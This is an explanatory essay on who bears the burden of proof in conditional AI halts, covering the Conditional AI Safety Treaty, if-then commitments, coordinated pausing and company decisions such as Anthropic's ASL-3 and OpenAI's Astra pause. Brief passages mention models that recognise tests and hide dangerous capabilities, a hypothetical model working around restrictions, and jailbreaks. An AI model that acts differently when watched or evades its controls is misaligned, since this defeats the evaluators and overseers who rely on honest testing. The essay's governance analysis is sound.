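# Who bears the burden of proof in conditional AI treaties and pauses

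## What it means to bear the burden of proof in an AI halt

A conditional AI halt is a required stop to work on an advanced AI model that begins or ends depending on evidence about the model's safety. It may cover training, the developer's internal use of the model, or its release. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that contain such halts, legislators have written bills, and several AI companies have policies under which they would delay their own models. No treaty in force can halt AI development. The proposals differ on whether a developer must show that a model is safe before continuing, or whether someone else must show that it is dangerous before the developer has to stop.

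The models at issue are frontier models, roughly the most capable AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines them by what they can do rather than by a fixed size, because the frontier moves as the technology advances. Developers examine these models with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a weapon. Government AI security institutes, many of which began as AI safety institutes, also run these evaluations.

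The tests are not always conclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies' tests of new models in 2025 could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a model might answer hard biology questions well, but nobody has established whether its answers would get a beginner through the laboratory work.

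Suppose a developer's test results cannot show whether the risk from its model is acceptable. A prove-safety rule would stop development, because it forbids the work until the developer shows that the risk is acceptable. A prove-danger rule would let development continue, because it allows the work until evaluators show that the risk is unacceptable. The real companies added safeguards and released their models.

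### Burden, standard and default

The burden of proof is the duty to produce convincing evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. *Schaffer v. Weast* (O'Connor, 2005), a US Supreme Court decision, separates the burden of persuasion (who loses when the evidence is closely balanced) from the burden of production (who must come forward with evidence at a given point). An AI rule can assign these burdens to different parties. For example, a developer might have to hand over all its test results while the evaluators still have to make the case for a halt.

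That lawsuit shows how the burden of proof can decide a close case. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities objected to a Maryland school district's plan for him. The administrative judge found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then returned the burden to the parents because they were the side seeking relief.

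Rule-makers can also specify who wins when the evidence is even. For some years the US Department of Labor applied a "true doubt" rule to claims for work-related disability and death, which gave ties to the claimant. *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (O'Connor, 1994) struck the rule down because the governing statute put the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order.

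The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. *Addington v. Texas* (Burger, 1979) sets out the three standards that American courts use. In a civil suit over money, the plaintiff must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the claim is more likely true than not, and the two sides share the risk of a wrong verdict about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so society bears almost all the risk of error and accepts that some guilty people will go free. "Clear and convincing" evidence is an intermediate standard, which courts require in matters such as fraud and deportation.

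The default is whether development continues or halts while nothing has been proved either way. The education statute in the Maryland case had a "stay-put" clause, which kept a child in the current placement until the dispute ended. The default usually matches the burden of proof, but a drafter can set the two separately. For example, a rule could place the burden on evaluators but still halt a model for ninety days of testing, then let it proceed unless they had shown danger by the end.

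### Why the burden matters only in unclear cases

Both rules stop a model that the evidence plainly shows is dangerous and allow one that it plainly shows is safe. In ordinary litigation, who bears the burden rarely changes the result. O'Connor thought that "very few cases will be in evidentiary equipoise", and that is probably right at the civil standard, where a judge has to decide on the burden alone only when the evidence is almost exactly balanced.

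There are two reasons to expect the burden of proof to decide a much larger share of cases in AI. One is that the standard of proof may be higher. Suppose, as a simplification, that evaluators could put a probability on a model being unacceptably dangerous. If each rule requires the party with the burden to show only that it is more likely right than wrong, the prove-safety and prove-danger rules give different results only at exactly 50%. If each requires 95% confidence, the prove-safety rule stops every model above 5%, while the prove-danger rule stops only those at 95% or more, so the burden decides the outcome for every model in between.

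The other reason is that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reaches this conclusion from a review of the literature, and notes that rewording a prompt can significantly change the result. It also cites a statement by the UK's institute that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The paper summarises the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which cannot do the tasks in a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but a model which can do them is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much less than guiding an amateur to a weapon. Poor performance on such a test has since become weaker evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous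 capabilities could go undetected before release.

A weak standard of proof can undo a strict burden, so a rule's name is not enough to judge how strict it is. Suppose a prove-safety rule requires a developer to show only that its model is more likely safe than not. A model with a 40% chance of being unacceptably dangerous would pass. A prove-danger rule that requires evaluators to show only a 10% chance of unacceptable danger would stop that model, even though it is nominally the more permissive rule. In practice, a weak standard is likely to be harder to notice. A regulator might accept "our tests found no evidence of danger" as proof of safety, in which case thin testing helps the developer under either rule.

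A standard can also be too high for anyone to meet. In *Addington v. Texas*, the state wanted to commit a man indefinitely to a mental hospital, and his lawyers argued that it should have to meet the criminal standard of proof. The Court thought a bare preponderance of the evidence was too little, given what the man stood to lose. But it also rejected the criminal standard, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person is likely to be dangerous. It chose the middle standard. Predicting what a model will do when millions of people use it looks at least as hard as predicting whether a person will be dangerous, so evaluators held to the criminal standard might never be able to halt anything. A comparable standard for developers might prevent them from ever starting. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) argues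 that developers should have to prove safety, but concedes that AI experts do not know how to do so, which means that the rule, strictly applied, would amount to a ban for now.

### The two possible mistakes

Whoever applies a rule can go wrong in two ways.

| | The model is halted | The model is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is in fact acceptably safe** | False halt | Correct |
| **The model is in fact unacceptably dangerous** | Correct | Missed danger |

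If the standards are equally demanding, requiring proof of safety leads to more false halts, while requiring proof of danger leads to more missed dangers. Better tests reduce both errors, but moving the burden only trades one for the other, so much of the argument over who should bear it is about which error is worse. Miotti thinks missed dangers are obviously worse when extinction is at stake, because waiting for proof that a model already has dangerous capabilities may mean acting too late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

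The harm from a false halt depends a good deal on whether anyone will correct it. Burger accepted a lower standard of proof for civil commitment than for criminal conviction in part because doctors and relatives keep observing the patient and can get a mistaken commitment reversed. A mistaken halt may go uncorrected unless the rule provides for review.

People also assign the burden on grounds other than the cost of mistakes. Courts usually place it on the party who wants to change the present state of affairs, but this rule does not settle much for AI, because a developer will call the halt the change and a critic will say that the new model is. Another ground is who knows more. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that it is more efficient to put the burden on developers, because they have much better access to information and expertise than regulators do. (A safety case is a structured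 argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level in a given setting.) The Maryland parents tried the same argument against their school district. O'Connor replied that the law had already dealt with the imbalance by giving parents the right to see the school's records and to get an independent evaluation, at public expense if necessary. Evaluators with equally good access to a model could perhaps carry the burden without much disadvantage, but without that access the argument from knowledge seems strong.

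### Starting a halt and ending one

The burden of proof discussed so far is for starting a halt. A rule may assign the burden for ending one differently or leave it unassigned.

A prove-danger rule usually turns into a prove-safety rule once the halt has begun. The evaluators have shown a danger, and the default is now to halt development. The developer is the party asking for a change, so it must show that the problem is fixed before it can resume. O'Connor's 1994 opinion describes a similar shift in American labour law. An employee who claims to have been dismissed for union activity must first persuade the labour board that hostility to the union contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

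After the burden switches, the developer generally has the harder task. Evaluators can start a halt with one convincing demonstration of one dangerous capability. To end it, the developer has to show that the retrained or better-guarded model will not do the same thing again, and perhaps that it will do nothing comparable. Miotti claims that no company has safeguards that provably remove a dangerous capability. If so, a halt that began under the permissive rule could last as long as one under the strict rule, and companies that expect this have a reason to fight hard over the first finding.

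The burden of proof does not have to switch. A halt that expires on a fixed date unless the evaluators renew it keeps the burden on them throughout. Other drafts build in the switch. One proposed framework convention, which Scholefield and colleagues summarise, would prohibit development beyond an unacceptable level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". The length of the halt then depends on the standard used by whoever decides what is adequate.

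### Questions to put to each design

Before any burden applies, a rule has to say which models it covers. Most proposals for international agreements use a compute threshold, which applies the rules to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare start regulating at levels between 10^21 and 10^25. The main appeal of this measure is that it is easy to count, but it is becoming a worse measure of danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that later rounds of training, and the computing power a model uses while it runs, now matter more than they did when regulators chose to measure the initial training run. Nobody has to prove anything about models below the threshold, so a badly placed threshold can matter more than the burden of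 proof itself.

For the models that a rule does cover, the questions are these:

- Who must show what?
- To whom must they show it?
- To what standard?
- By when?
- What happens in the meantime?

The 1938 US drug law shows why the later questions deserve as much attention as the first. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States, and the next year Congress required drug firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) treats the law as an early form of approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit consent. It was a prove-safety rule, since the firm had to show the Food and Drug Administration that the drug was safe and could not sell it in the meantime. But the agency had only 60 days to refuse. If a regulator's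 silence counts as consent, the firm bears the burden only until the deadline passes, after which the regulator must prove its case against a product already on sale. Congress lengthened the period to 180 days in 1962, after a second drug disaster.

Who bears the burden of proof affects how long it takes to stop training, internal use or release after the first sign that a model may be dangerous. Under a prove-danger rule, the model keeps running while those seeking a halt build their case. Under a prove-safety rule, the stop should already be in place, and the developer has to wait. Which activity stops also matters, because a ban on release alone leaves the company free to use the model internally.

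Error covers both mistakes in the table, false halts and missed dangers.

The burden of proof affects how a developer would try to capture a rule, meaning to bend it, or those who apply it, to the interests of the parties it should restrain. If the rule requires proof that a model is dangerous, doubt favours the developer, who gains from anything that limits the evidence, such as short testing periods or restricted access to the model. If the rule requires proof that the model is safe, doubt keeps it off the market, so the developer does better to seek a say in what will count as proof.

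## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, countries would agree now to halt AI training later, if AI systems come too close to escaping human control. The proposal comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival. Its director, Otto Barten, set out the idea in Time in November 2024. Scholefield, Barten and colleagues developed it into a list of provisions in March 2025. Training would continue until something triggers the halt, which resembles a prove-danger rule, but both texts also contain clauses that put the burden of proof on developers.

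### Why Barten chose a conditional halt

Barten had earlier argued for a plain pause. His author page at *Time* lists "An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction" from July 2023 and "How to Hit Pause on AI" from May 2024. By November 2024 he was writing that many people found an immediate global pause politically unpalatable, because artificial general intelligence (AGI, machines with human-like cognition) might still be far off and AI could do a lot of good in the meantime.

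But he wanted negotiations to start before the danger was visible. He thought that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might bring AGI within a few months of training, and that the rules therefore had to exist beforehand. He borrowed the treaty's form from "if-then commitments", which take effect if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended such commitments in the journal *Science*.

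In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), an episode of the London Futurists podcast, Barten said he would hesitate to stop AI development that day even if he could, because AI was probably not at a dangerous level yet and there were large economic reasons to continue. He thought a conditional treaty would solve a coordination problem, since the United States and China might each be willing to stop only if the other did. It would also solve a timing problem, because the duty to halt would apply only once AI had become dangerous. For that reason, he argued, someone who doubts that AI will ever be dangerous has no rational reason to refuse to sign.

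That seems too strong. A sceptical government that signed would accept audits, reporting duties and perhaps inspections from the first day, and it would risk an unnecessary halt. That risk is much larger if doubt alone can stop a model, because a sceptic has no reason to expect the evaluators to share his confidence. Barten's appeal to sceptics therefore works only if the treaty requires proof of danger before a halt.

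The sudden breakthroughs he describes would also make a conditional halt harder to apply. If a single training run could go from harmless to uncontrollable in a few months, somebody would have to run the right test partway through. Barten said on the podcast that he hoped for gradual progress and that a fast jump would be quite dangerous.

### From the threshold to the pause

Scholefield and colleagues begin with a compute threshold but propose no number for it. The AI security institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other measures to it. Some earlier proposals give testers less discretion. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, for example, would have the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Under the Observatory's version, the institutes would also decide which models to examine and whether those models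 pass.

Models above the threshold would undergo audits consisting of evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. The institutes or other public bodies would carry out some of the evaluations with "grey or white box" access, which lets them examine a model's inner workings and not just its answers. The fullest access includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and permission to train it further. The tests would take place during development, at intervals the institutes approve. They are the treaty's protection against a sudden jump in capability, and their effectiveness depends on the length of the intervals.

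Accredited private firms could meanwhile audit the developer's information security, risk management procedures and "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry for how seriously an organisation's people take safety in practice.

The institutes then judge whether the model's risk of loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use is acceptable. If an institute finds the risk unacceptable, the member states should ensure that the model's development is paused. In the Time article, only loss of control triggers the halt.

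The two texts differ on how much training would stop. In Time, Barten wrote that signatories would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders", so one finding could stop several companies at once. The 2025 provisions pause only the model that failed, so rivals could keep training until their own models failed. Neither text has a separate clause for withdrawing a model already on sale or stopping a company from using a finished model internally. Neither sets a deadline for starting the pause or a procedure for ending it.

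In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues describe a network of institutes "with authority to pause development", but the provisions give states ultimate responsibility for enforcement, including the pause itself. The US government, for example, would have to make an American company stop. If the government disagreed with the finding, or took months to act on it, the institutes could not halt the run themselves.

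Other countries would check compliance by watching the supply of AI chips. Cloud providers would have to know who their customers are, as banks do, and report how much computing power they use. Authorities could track chip shipments through customs and financial records, and look for data centres by satellite or by their energy consumption. Inspectors could visit routinely, or at short notice when a state suspected cheating, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The authors consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible of these methods, and tracking devices built into the chips the least feasible. Barten said on the podcast that policing individual programmers makes little sense when almost everything in the supply chain passes through a few points, including a single German company that makes mirrors needed for chip production.

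Even if all of this verification worked perfectly, it would not shift the burden of proof, because it can show that someone is training a large model but not whether the model is dangerous.

The treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory, although several other proposals would reserve the most advanced work for one. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty has a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models above 10^23 FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil propose a consortium called MAGIC for those above 10^24. Scholefield and colleagues reject the idea, and they would ideally apply the treaty to government and military models as well. Without exemptions, nobody could escape a halt by moving a model to a favoured institution, but researchers would also have no sanctioned place to keep working on a halted model, even to find out whether it could be made safe.

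### What happens to an undetermined model

In the provision on model audits, Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. They then write that states should ensure a pause if the institutes "determine" that it does.

Suppose an institute tests a model halfway through training. The model completes long tasks without help and has twice worked around a restriction, but the testers cannot agree on whether it could evade its developer's control. Under the first sentence, the developer does not have permission to continue because the institute is not convinced that the risk is acceptable, but under the second, training continues because the institute has not determined that the risk is unacceptable.

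There is a fair case for following the second sentence. Only that sentence specifies a consequence, and a developer's lawyer would call the first an aim for the testing programme. Barten's summary on the forum LessWrong, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, also describes a pause when the institutes "determine" that the risks have become unacceptable. The strict reading, under which the institutes must be convinced that a model is safe, might also defeat the treaty's purpose. Evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so the institutes would have to stop every model above the threshold, which is the immediate pause that Barten was trying to avoid.

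But on the permissive reading, a model may continue whether or not the institutes are convinced, so it is hard to see what the requirement in the first sentence is for. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that researchers disagree about whether developers should prove the absence of dangerous capabilities or go further and demonstrate safety, and it does not choose between the two.

Under a third sentence, the institutes "may also require" safety cases with quantified limits on risk, which lets them decide case by case who bears the burden of proof. If an institute requires a safety case, the burden falls on the developer; otherwise, the institute may have to bear it. Two institutes could therefore treat identical models differently without either breaking the treaty.

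The Time article divides the burden by stage. AI far below the level at which humans might lose control is unaffected, and Barten placed all AI of November 2024 in that group. Nothing halts until the institutes show that AI has come too close to that level. After that, narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or finding medicines, may continue freely. More general systems may continue only if their developers can show a regulator that the risk of losing control is below a very low figure, "say, 0.002% per year".

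On the podcast, Barten added another condition. Countries would pause dangerous training runs if AI came too close to a serious threat and "alignment has not been conclusively solved" (alignment means making AI act according to human values). The word "conclusively" puts most of the burden of proof for this condition on developers. If the institutes have shown a dangerous capability and the evidence about alignment is mixed, training would stop.

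| Clause | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, "should be convinced" | In effect the developer: the risk is acceptable | Development stops |
| 2025 paper, "determine" | The institutes: the risk is unacceptable | Development continues |
| 2025 paper, optional safety case | The developer, if an institute asks: the risk is below a set level | Development stops, if the case is a condition of continuing |
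| *Time* article, before the trigger | The institutes: AI is too close to loss of control | Training continues |
| *Time* article, after the trigger | The developer: the risk is below about 0.002% a year | Training stops, except for narrow AI |

Under the reading that fits most of the texts, the proposal is therefore a hybrid in which evaluators must show danger to start a halt and developers must then show safety to be released from it. The 2025 provisions leave this open, however. A drafter could settle the question in one sentence by stating whether development may continue while an institute is undecided.

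### The 0.002% figure

In Time, Barten described 0.002% a year, or one chance in 50,000, as "the safety threshold we accept for nuclear reactors", without naming a regulator or a standard. Scholefield and colleagues, in a footnote on safety cases, cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of a "core damage frequency" of less than one in 10,000 a year, or 0.01%. Barten's figure is five times stricter, and neither text explains the difference. Barten offered the figure as an example, and the 2025 provisions replace it with unspecified "quantified levels".

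The comparison with reactors is also loose because the accidents differ in severity. Core damage is damage to the fuel inside one reactor, and the containment building may keep it from harming anyone outside, whereas loss of control over an advanced AI might, in Barten's own view, end in human extinction. A society that tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage has therefore not agreed to a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing control of an advanced AI.

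The total risk also depends on the number of models. A single model exactly at the 0.002% limit would have about a 0.2% chance of escaping control over a century. With fifty such models, the chance that at least one escapes would be about 9.5%, if their risks were independent. On the podcast, Barten cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly one in ten risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, and called it probably realistic. So if each loss of control meant catastrophe, an industry in which every developer met the standard could still carry about as much risk as the treaty is meant to prevent. A limit on the total risk from all models would avoid this, but someone would have to divide the allowance between companies and countries.

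The standard is also so demanding that a developer who had to meet it today would almost certainly fail, however safe the model was. Engineers estimate reactor risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes, which they know from decades of experience. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems escaping control, and showing a risk of one in 50,000 by testing alone would take an enormous number of trials.

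### Objections and replies

Barten posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it is now titled *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. A reader complained that the original headline was clickbait because it promised a solution to AI's existential risk, while the article left the crucial details for the institutes to work out later. Barten changed the headline and replied that he aimed to outline a solution, and that others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause".

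*What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, an essay on LessWrong, offers a general defence of leaving gaps like this. It argues that treaties in which countries give up something significant never begin with every detail settled. Negotiators share information, find problems and trade concessions, and until they do, nobody knows what the United States or China would refuse. This is a good reason to start talks without an exact compute threshold. It is a weaker reason to leave open the question of when to pause, because the Observatory would hand that question to the institutes, who would answer it after the countries had signed. Governments would be agreeing to a halt without knowing how much evidence could trigger it. They can reasonably leave the design of tests to specialists, but whether an undecided case counts as a pass is a political choice that they could make in advance.

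PipFoweraker raised a different worry in a comment on *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. He praised the paper but doubted that dominant countries would give up their advantage, noting how hard it is to get large economies to accept meaningful limits on carbon. The leading AI powers, he added, saw each other as strategic competitors and had recently become less willing to bind themselves. He suggested that groups such as the EU, the African Union and ASEAN might put pressure on them. Barten thanked him and called the approach interesting, but did not answer the objection. Scholefield and colleagues think the most promising incentives are trade and a share in AI's benefits, but these would probably appeal more to countries without advanced AI than to the two whose signatures the treaty needs.

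Barten also wrote, in reply to a reader of the LessWrong post *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, that if such a treaty prevented unsafe projects, humanity would need neither alignment nor AI defences strong enough to beat a hostile AI. This is true if the halt lasts indefinitely, but the version he described on a podcast would lift it once alignment was conclusively solved. He had argued in *Time* that one friendly AI does not necessarily stop other, unfriendly ones. A developer that had aligned its own model could therefore meet the condition for continuing without removing that danger.

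By 2026 some writers wanted the steps in a different order. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), a September opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues for slowing down first and using the time to build verification, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities and shared monitoring of incidents. Barten would build these while development continues and halt only if they detected danger. His order sacrifices less if danger is far off, but if it is close, the tests his halt depends on may not be ready, and under the "determine" clause a model can continue if its test isn't ready.

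### Whether public institutes are independent enough

Barten argued that the institutes should decide because they know how to evaluate models and because they are public bodies, which in his view makes them independent of the mostly private developers. On the podcast, he said that developers are too absorbed in making their systems more capable to think much about safety, and that they own shares in the result. Academics, he said, have less money at stake but want the credit for publishing first. He thought it would be better for somebody other than the builders to weigh safety against economic benefit, as governments have traditionally done.

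This is a convincing case against letting companies judge themselves, but it does not show that an institute is independent of its own government, which may want its country's companies to win. A mistaken halt would hurt that country's economy, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall abroad. The government also controls the institute's budget, leadership and mission. The problem is clearest for the public and military models that the treaty would ideally cover, because the institute and the developer would both answer to the same government.

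A network might correct for national bias if its members checked each other's work. But Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run the most searching tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction, because these tests require deep access and security clearance. Members would then have to accept each other's results. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, so an American and a Chinese body, each testing its own country's models, would probably judge most of the models that matter. Barten listed China among the countries with an institute in 2024, but the 2025 paper reports that China had no official national institute, only five institutions that together did similar work.

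Events in 2026 suggest that the obstacle is real. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a campaigning article from June, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two models made by the American company Anthropic. Such a ban would make it very hard for a foreign institute to give a second opinion on those models. The article also describes the administration's new pre-release model reviews as voluntary, so even the American government's testers lacked the guaranteed access that the treaty assumes.

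Institutes that depend on companies' goodwill have some reason to preserve it. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scholefield and colleagues take this as evidence that public audits are workable, but it is evidence only that they can work when companies agree to them. Neither institute could have ordered a halt, and companies might have been less forthcoming if they had expected one. The UK's institute was also working with two leading developers on sketches of safety cases. This is a sensible way to learn how to write safety cases, but an institute that has helped design a form of argument may later find it harder to reject arguments of that form.

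Barten said on the podcast that treaty supporters disagree about whether a network of institutes or a central global organisation should make the decision, though he regarded this as a detail. A central body would be less open to influence from any one government, but countries would have to let it examine their most valuable and sensitive models. With a network, the treaty would need a rule for settling disagreements between institutes, and the 2025 provisions do not include one.

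Such a rule could matter as much as the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues list seven institutes or similar bodies: those of the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Suppose each tested every model and was right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A safe model would have a 52% chance of being paused if any one institute could order a pause, and a dangerous model would have the same chance of avoiding a pause if all seven had to agree. Real institutes would share data and methods, so their errors would overlap and both figures would be lower, but a developer would still much prefer the rule requiring all seven to agree.

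## If-then commitments in company safety policies

Barten borrowed the form of his treaty from if-then commitments, which several AI companies already had in their safety policies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A developer promises that if a model has capability X, the developer will either have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. As written, this is a prove-danger rule, since the developer doesn't have to do anything until someone finds the capability. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, recommended the approach partly because "no rules kick in until we have evidence that they should". In practice, the companies have sometimes acted because they could not show that a capability was absent.

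### Karnofsky's weapons-advice example

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. He calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. Here, the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. Karnofsky imagines that this person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise.

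The ideal test would give such people the model and compare their success with that of a group who had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run it, because the participants would be making and releasing real weapons. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. A human expert could play the part of the model and advise novices by chat, and evaluators could turn the novices' questions into a quick automated test. In 2024 most evaluators used a cheaper test and asked the model questions about chemistry and biology.

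These cheap tests can rule out danger from a weak model but, as Righetti argued, a model that passes them is not necessarily dangerous. For models that pass, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Success would still not prove that the model was dangerous in the real world, but no better test would be available, so he thought developers should then assume "a strong possibility" of the capability and act accordingly.

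The design also includes a buffer, so safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before it has clearly reached it. A wide buffer makes the rule much stricter than its wording implies, because a developer must protect a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set the buffer at a sixfold margin of further scaling. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations could not support such a precise prediction. Anthropic (2026) still acknowledges on its policy page that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish that margin.

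Karnofsky asks for two safeguards in the weapons example. The model must reliably withhold the advice even from determined users, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, since anyone with the weights can undo its training to refuse. A team of testers, perhaps from outside the company, would try to break the protections and approve them only if it failed. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not release the model or even store it, which Karnofsky thinks probably means pausing further development at the first warning signs. At this stage the burden is on the developer, and the delay ends when its safeguards are good enough.

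He thought this would appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, can sign the same promise and expect to do little more than run some tests. This suits sceptics better than Barten's treaty, because a doubtful result would often lead to extra safeguards rather than a halt. But sceptics still depend on the tests giving clear answers, because they would have to add the safeguards even for a harmless model if the tests could not show it was harmless.

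Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold back a commercial race for long, and he wanted governments to enforce them eventually. Until then, he suggested, companies could include "escape clauses" that release them if a rival without such commitments comes close to building a more capable model. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil reject voluntary company commitments as an answer to extinction risk.

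### When one failed test stops several developers

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a different answer to the problem of rivals in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). They would have rivals pause too, instead of releasing the careful developer from its promise. Under their proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers then hear about the result and pause their own related work.

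Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement with each other. They could all hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any model failed the auditor's tests. Or a law could require the tests and the pause. The agreements between companies may conflict with competition law, which can restrict rivals from jointly holding back their products.

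The pause ends when developers have studied the capability, put adequate precautions in place and reached certain safety thresholds. The burden of proof therefore moves to developers once somebody has found a danger, as it does in Barten's treaty. The pause would also apply to rival developers whose own models never failed a test.

If one developer's failed test requires every developer to pause, a false alarm does more harm. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance in a given year of failing a test with a model that is in fact acceptably safe. If their errors are independent, there is about a 23% chance that at least one fails and all five stop unnecessarily. But companies at the frontier build similar models, so a danger found in one company's model is some evidence about the others. A shared pause also makes it easier to admit a danger, because a developer that pauses alone loses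 customers to its competitors, while one that pauses with everybody else mostly loses time. The policies that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted have no such mechanism, and each company decides about its own models.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and against theft of model weights by non-state attackers. The company promised to apply these defences to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

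Anthropic first planned to use tests specified in advance to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. In October 2024 it began to require an affirmative case that the model was far enough below the threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version in force in the spring of 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if Anthropic could not make that case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold," apply ASL-3, and test again to confirm that the model did not need the next level up.

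That happened in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work on the policy, describes the decision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post defending the policy's later revision. He writes that the company applied ASL-3 because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and that more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

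OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for a "High" biology rating. It treated the agent as High as a precaution and released it with the corresponding safeguards.

The third case concerned hacking. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. The company thus stopped some internal work because of doubt alone, which had not happened in either of the biology cases. On 1 September, OpenAI classed the model as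 Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

In all three cases, the company acted without confirming the capability. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have carried on with its ordinary safeguards. Anyone who says they "cannot rule out" a danger assumes that somebody should have ruled it out, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the model is safe.

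But the company still judges itself. Its staff run most of the tests, and its executives decide whether the results are good enough. They also choose the standard of proof, and the phrase "cannot rule out" leaves them a lot of room. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely, so a company has to decide how small a chance it will ignore. A company that ignores chances under 20% and one that ignores chances under 1% could both say they had ruled a capability out.

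The companies also decide what happens after a model receives a risk rating. OpenAI's original framework, as Karnofsky described it for the Carnegie Endowment, barred further development of any model that was still rated Critical after the company had reduced its risks. A revision in April 2025 instead required sufficient safeguards during development. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. By the time of Astra, a Critical rating required stronger controls, and OpenAI could lift its own restrictions once it was satisfied with those controls.

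The biology decisions had real effects. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) on weapons questions far better than they would have without the policy. Many departments had to cooperate on protections that sometimes blocked legitimate customers, and he doubts they would have done so otherwise. A critic who replied to his post thought about ten hours of effort would still get around the protections on nearly any model, which is very little for someone planning an attack. He conceded he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

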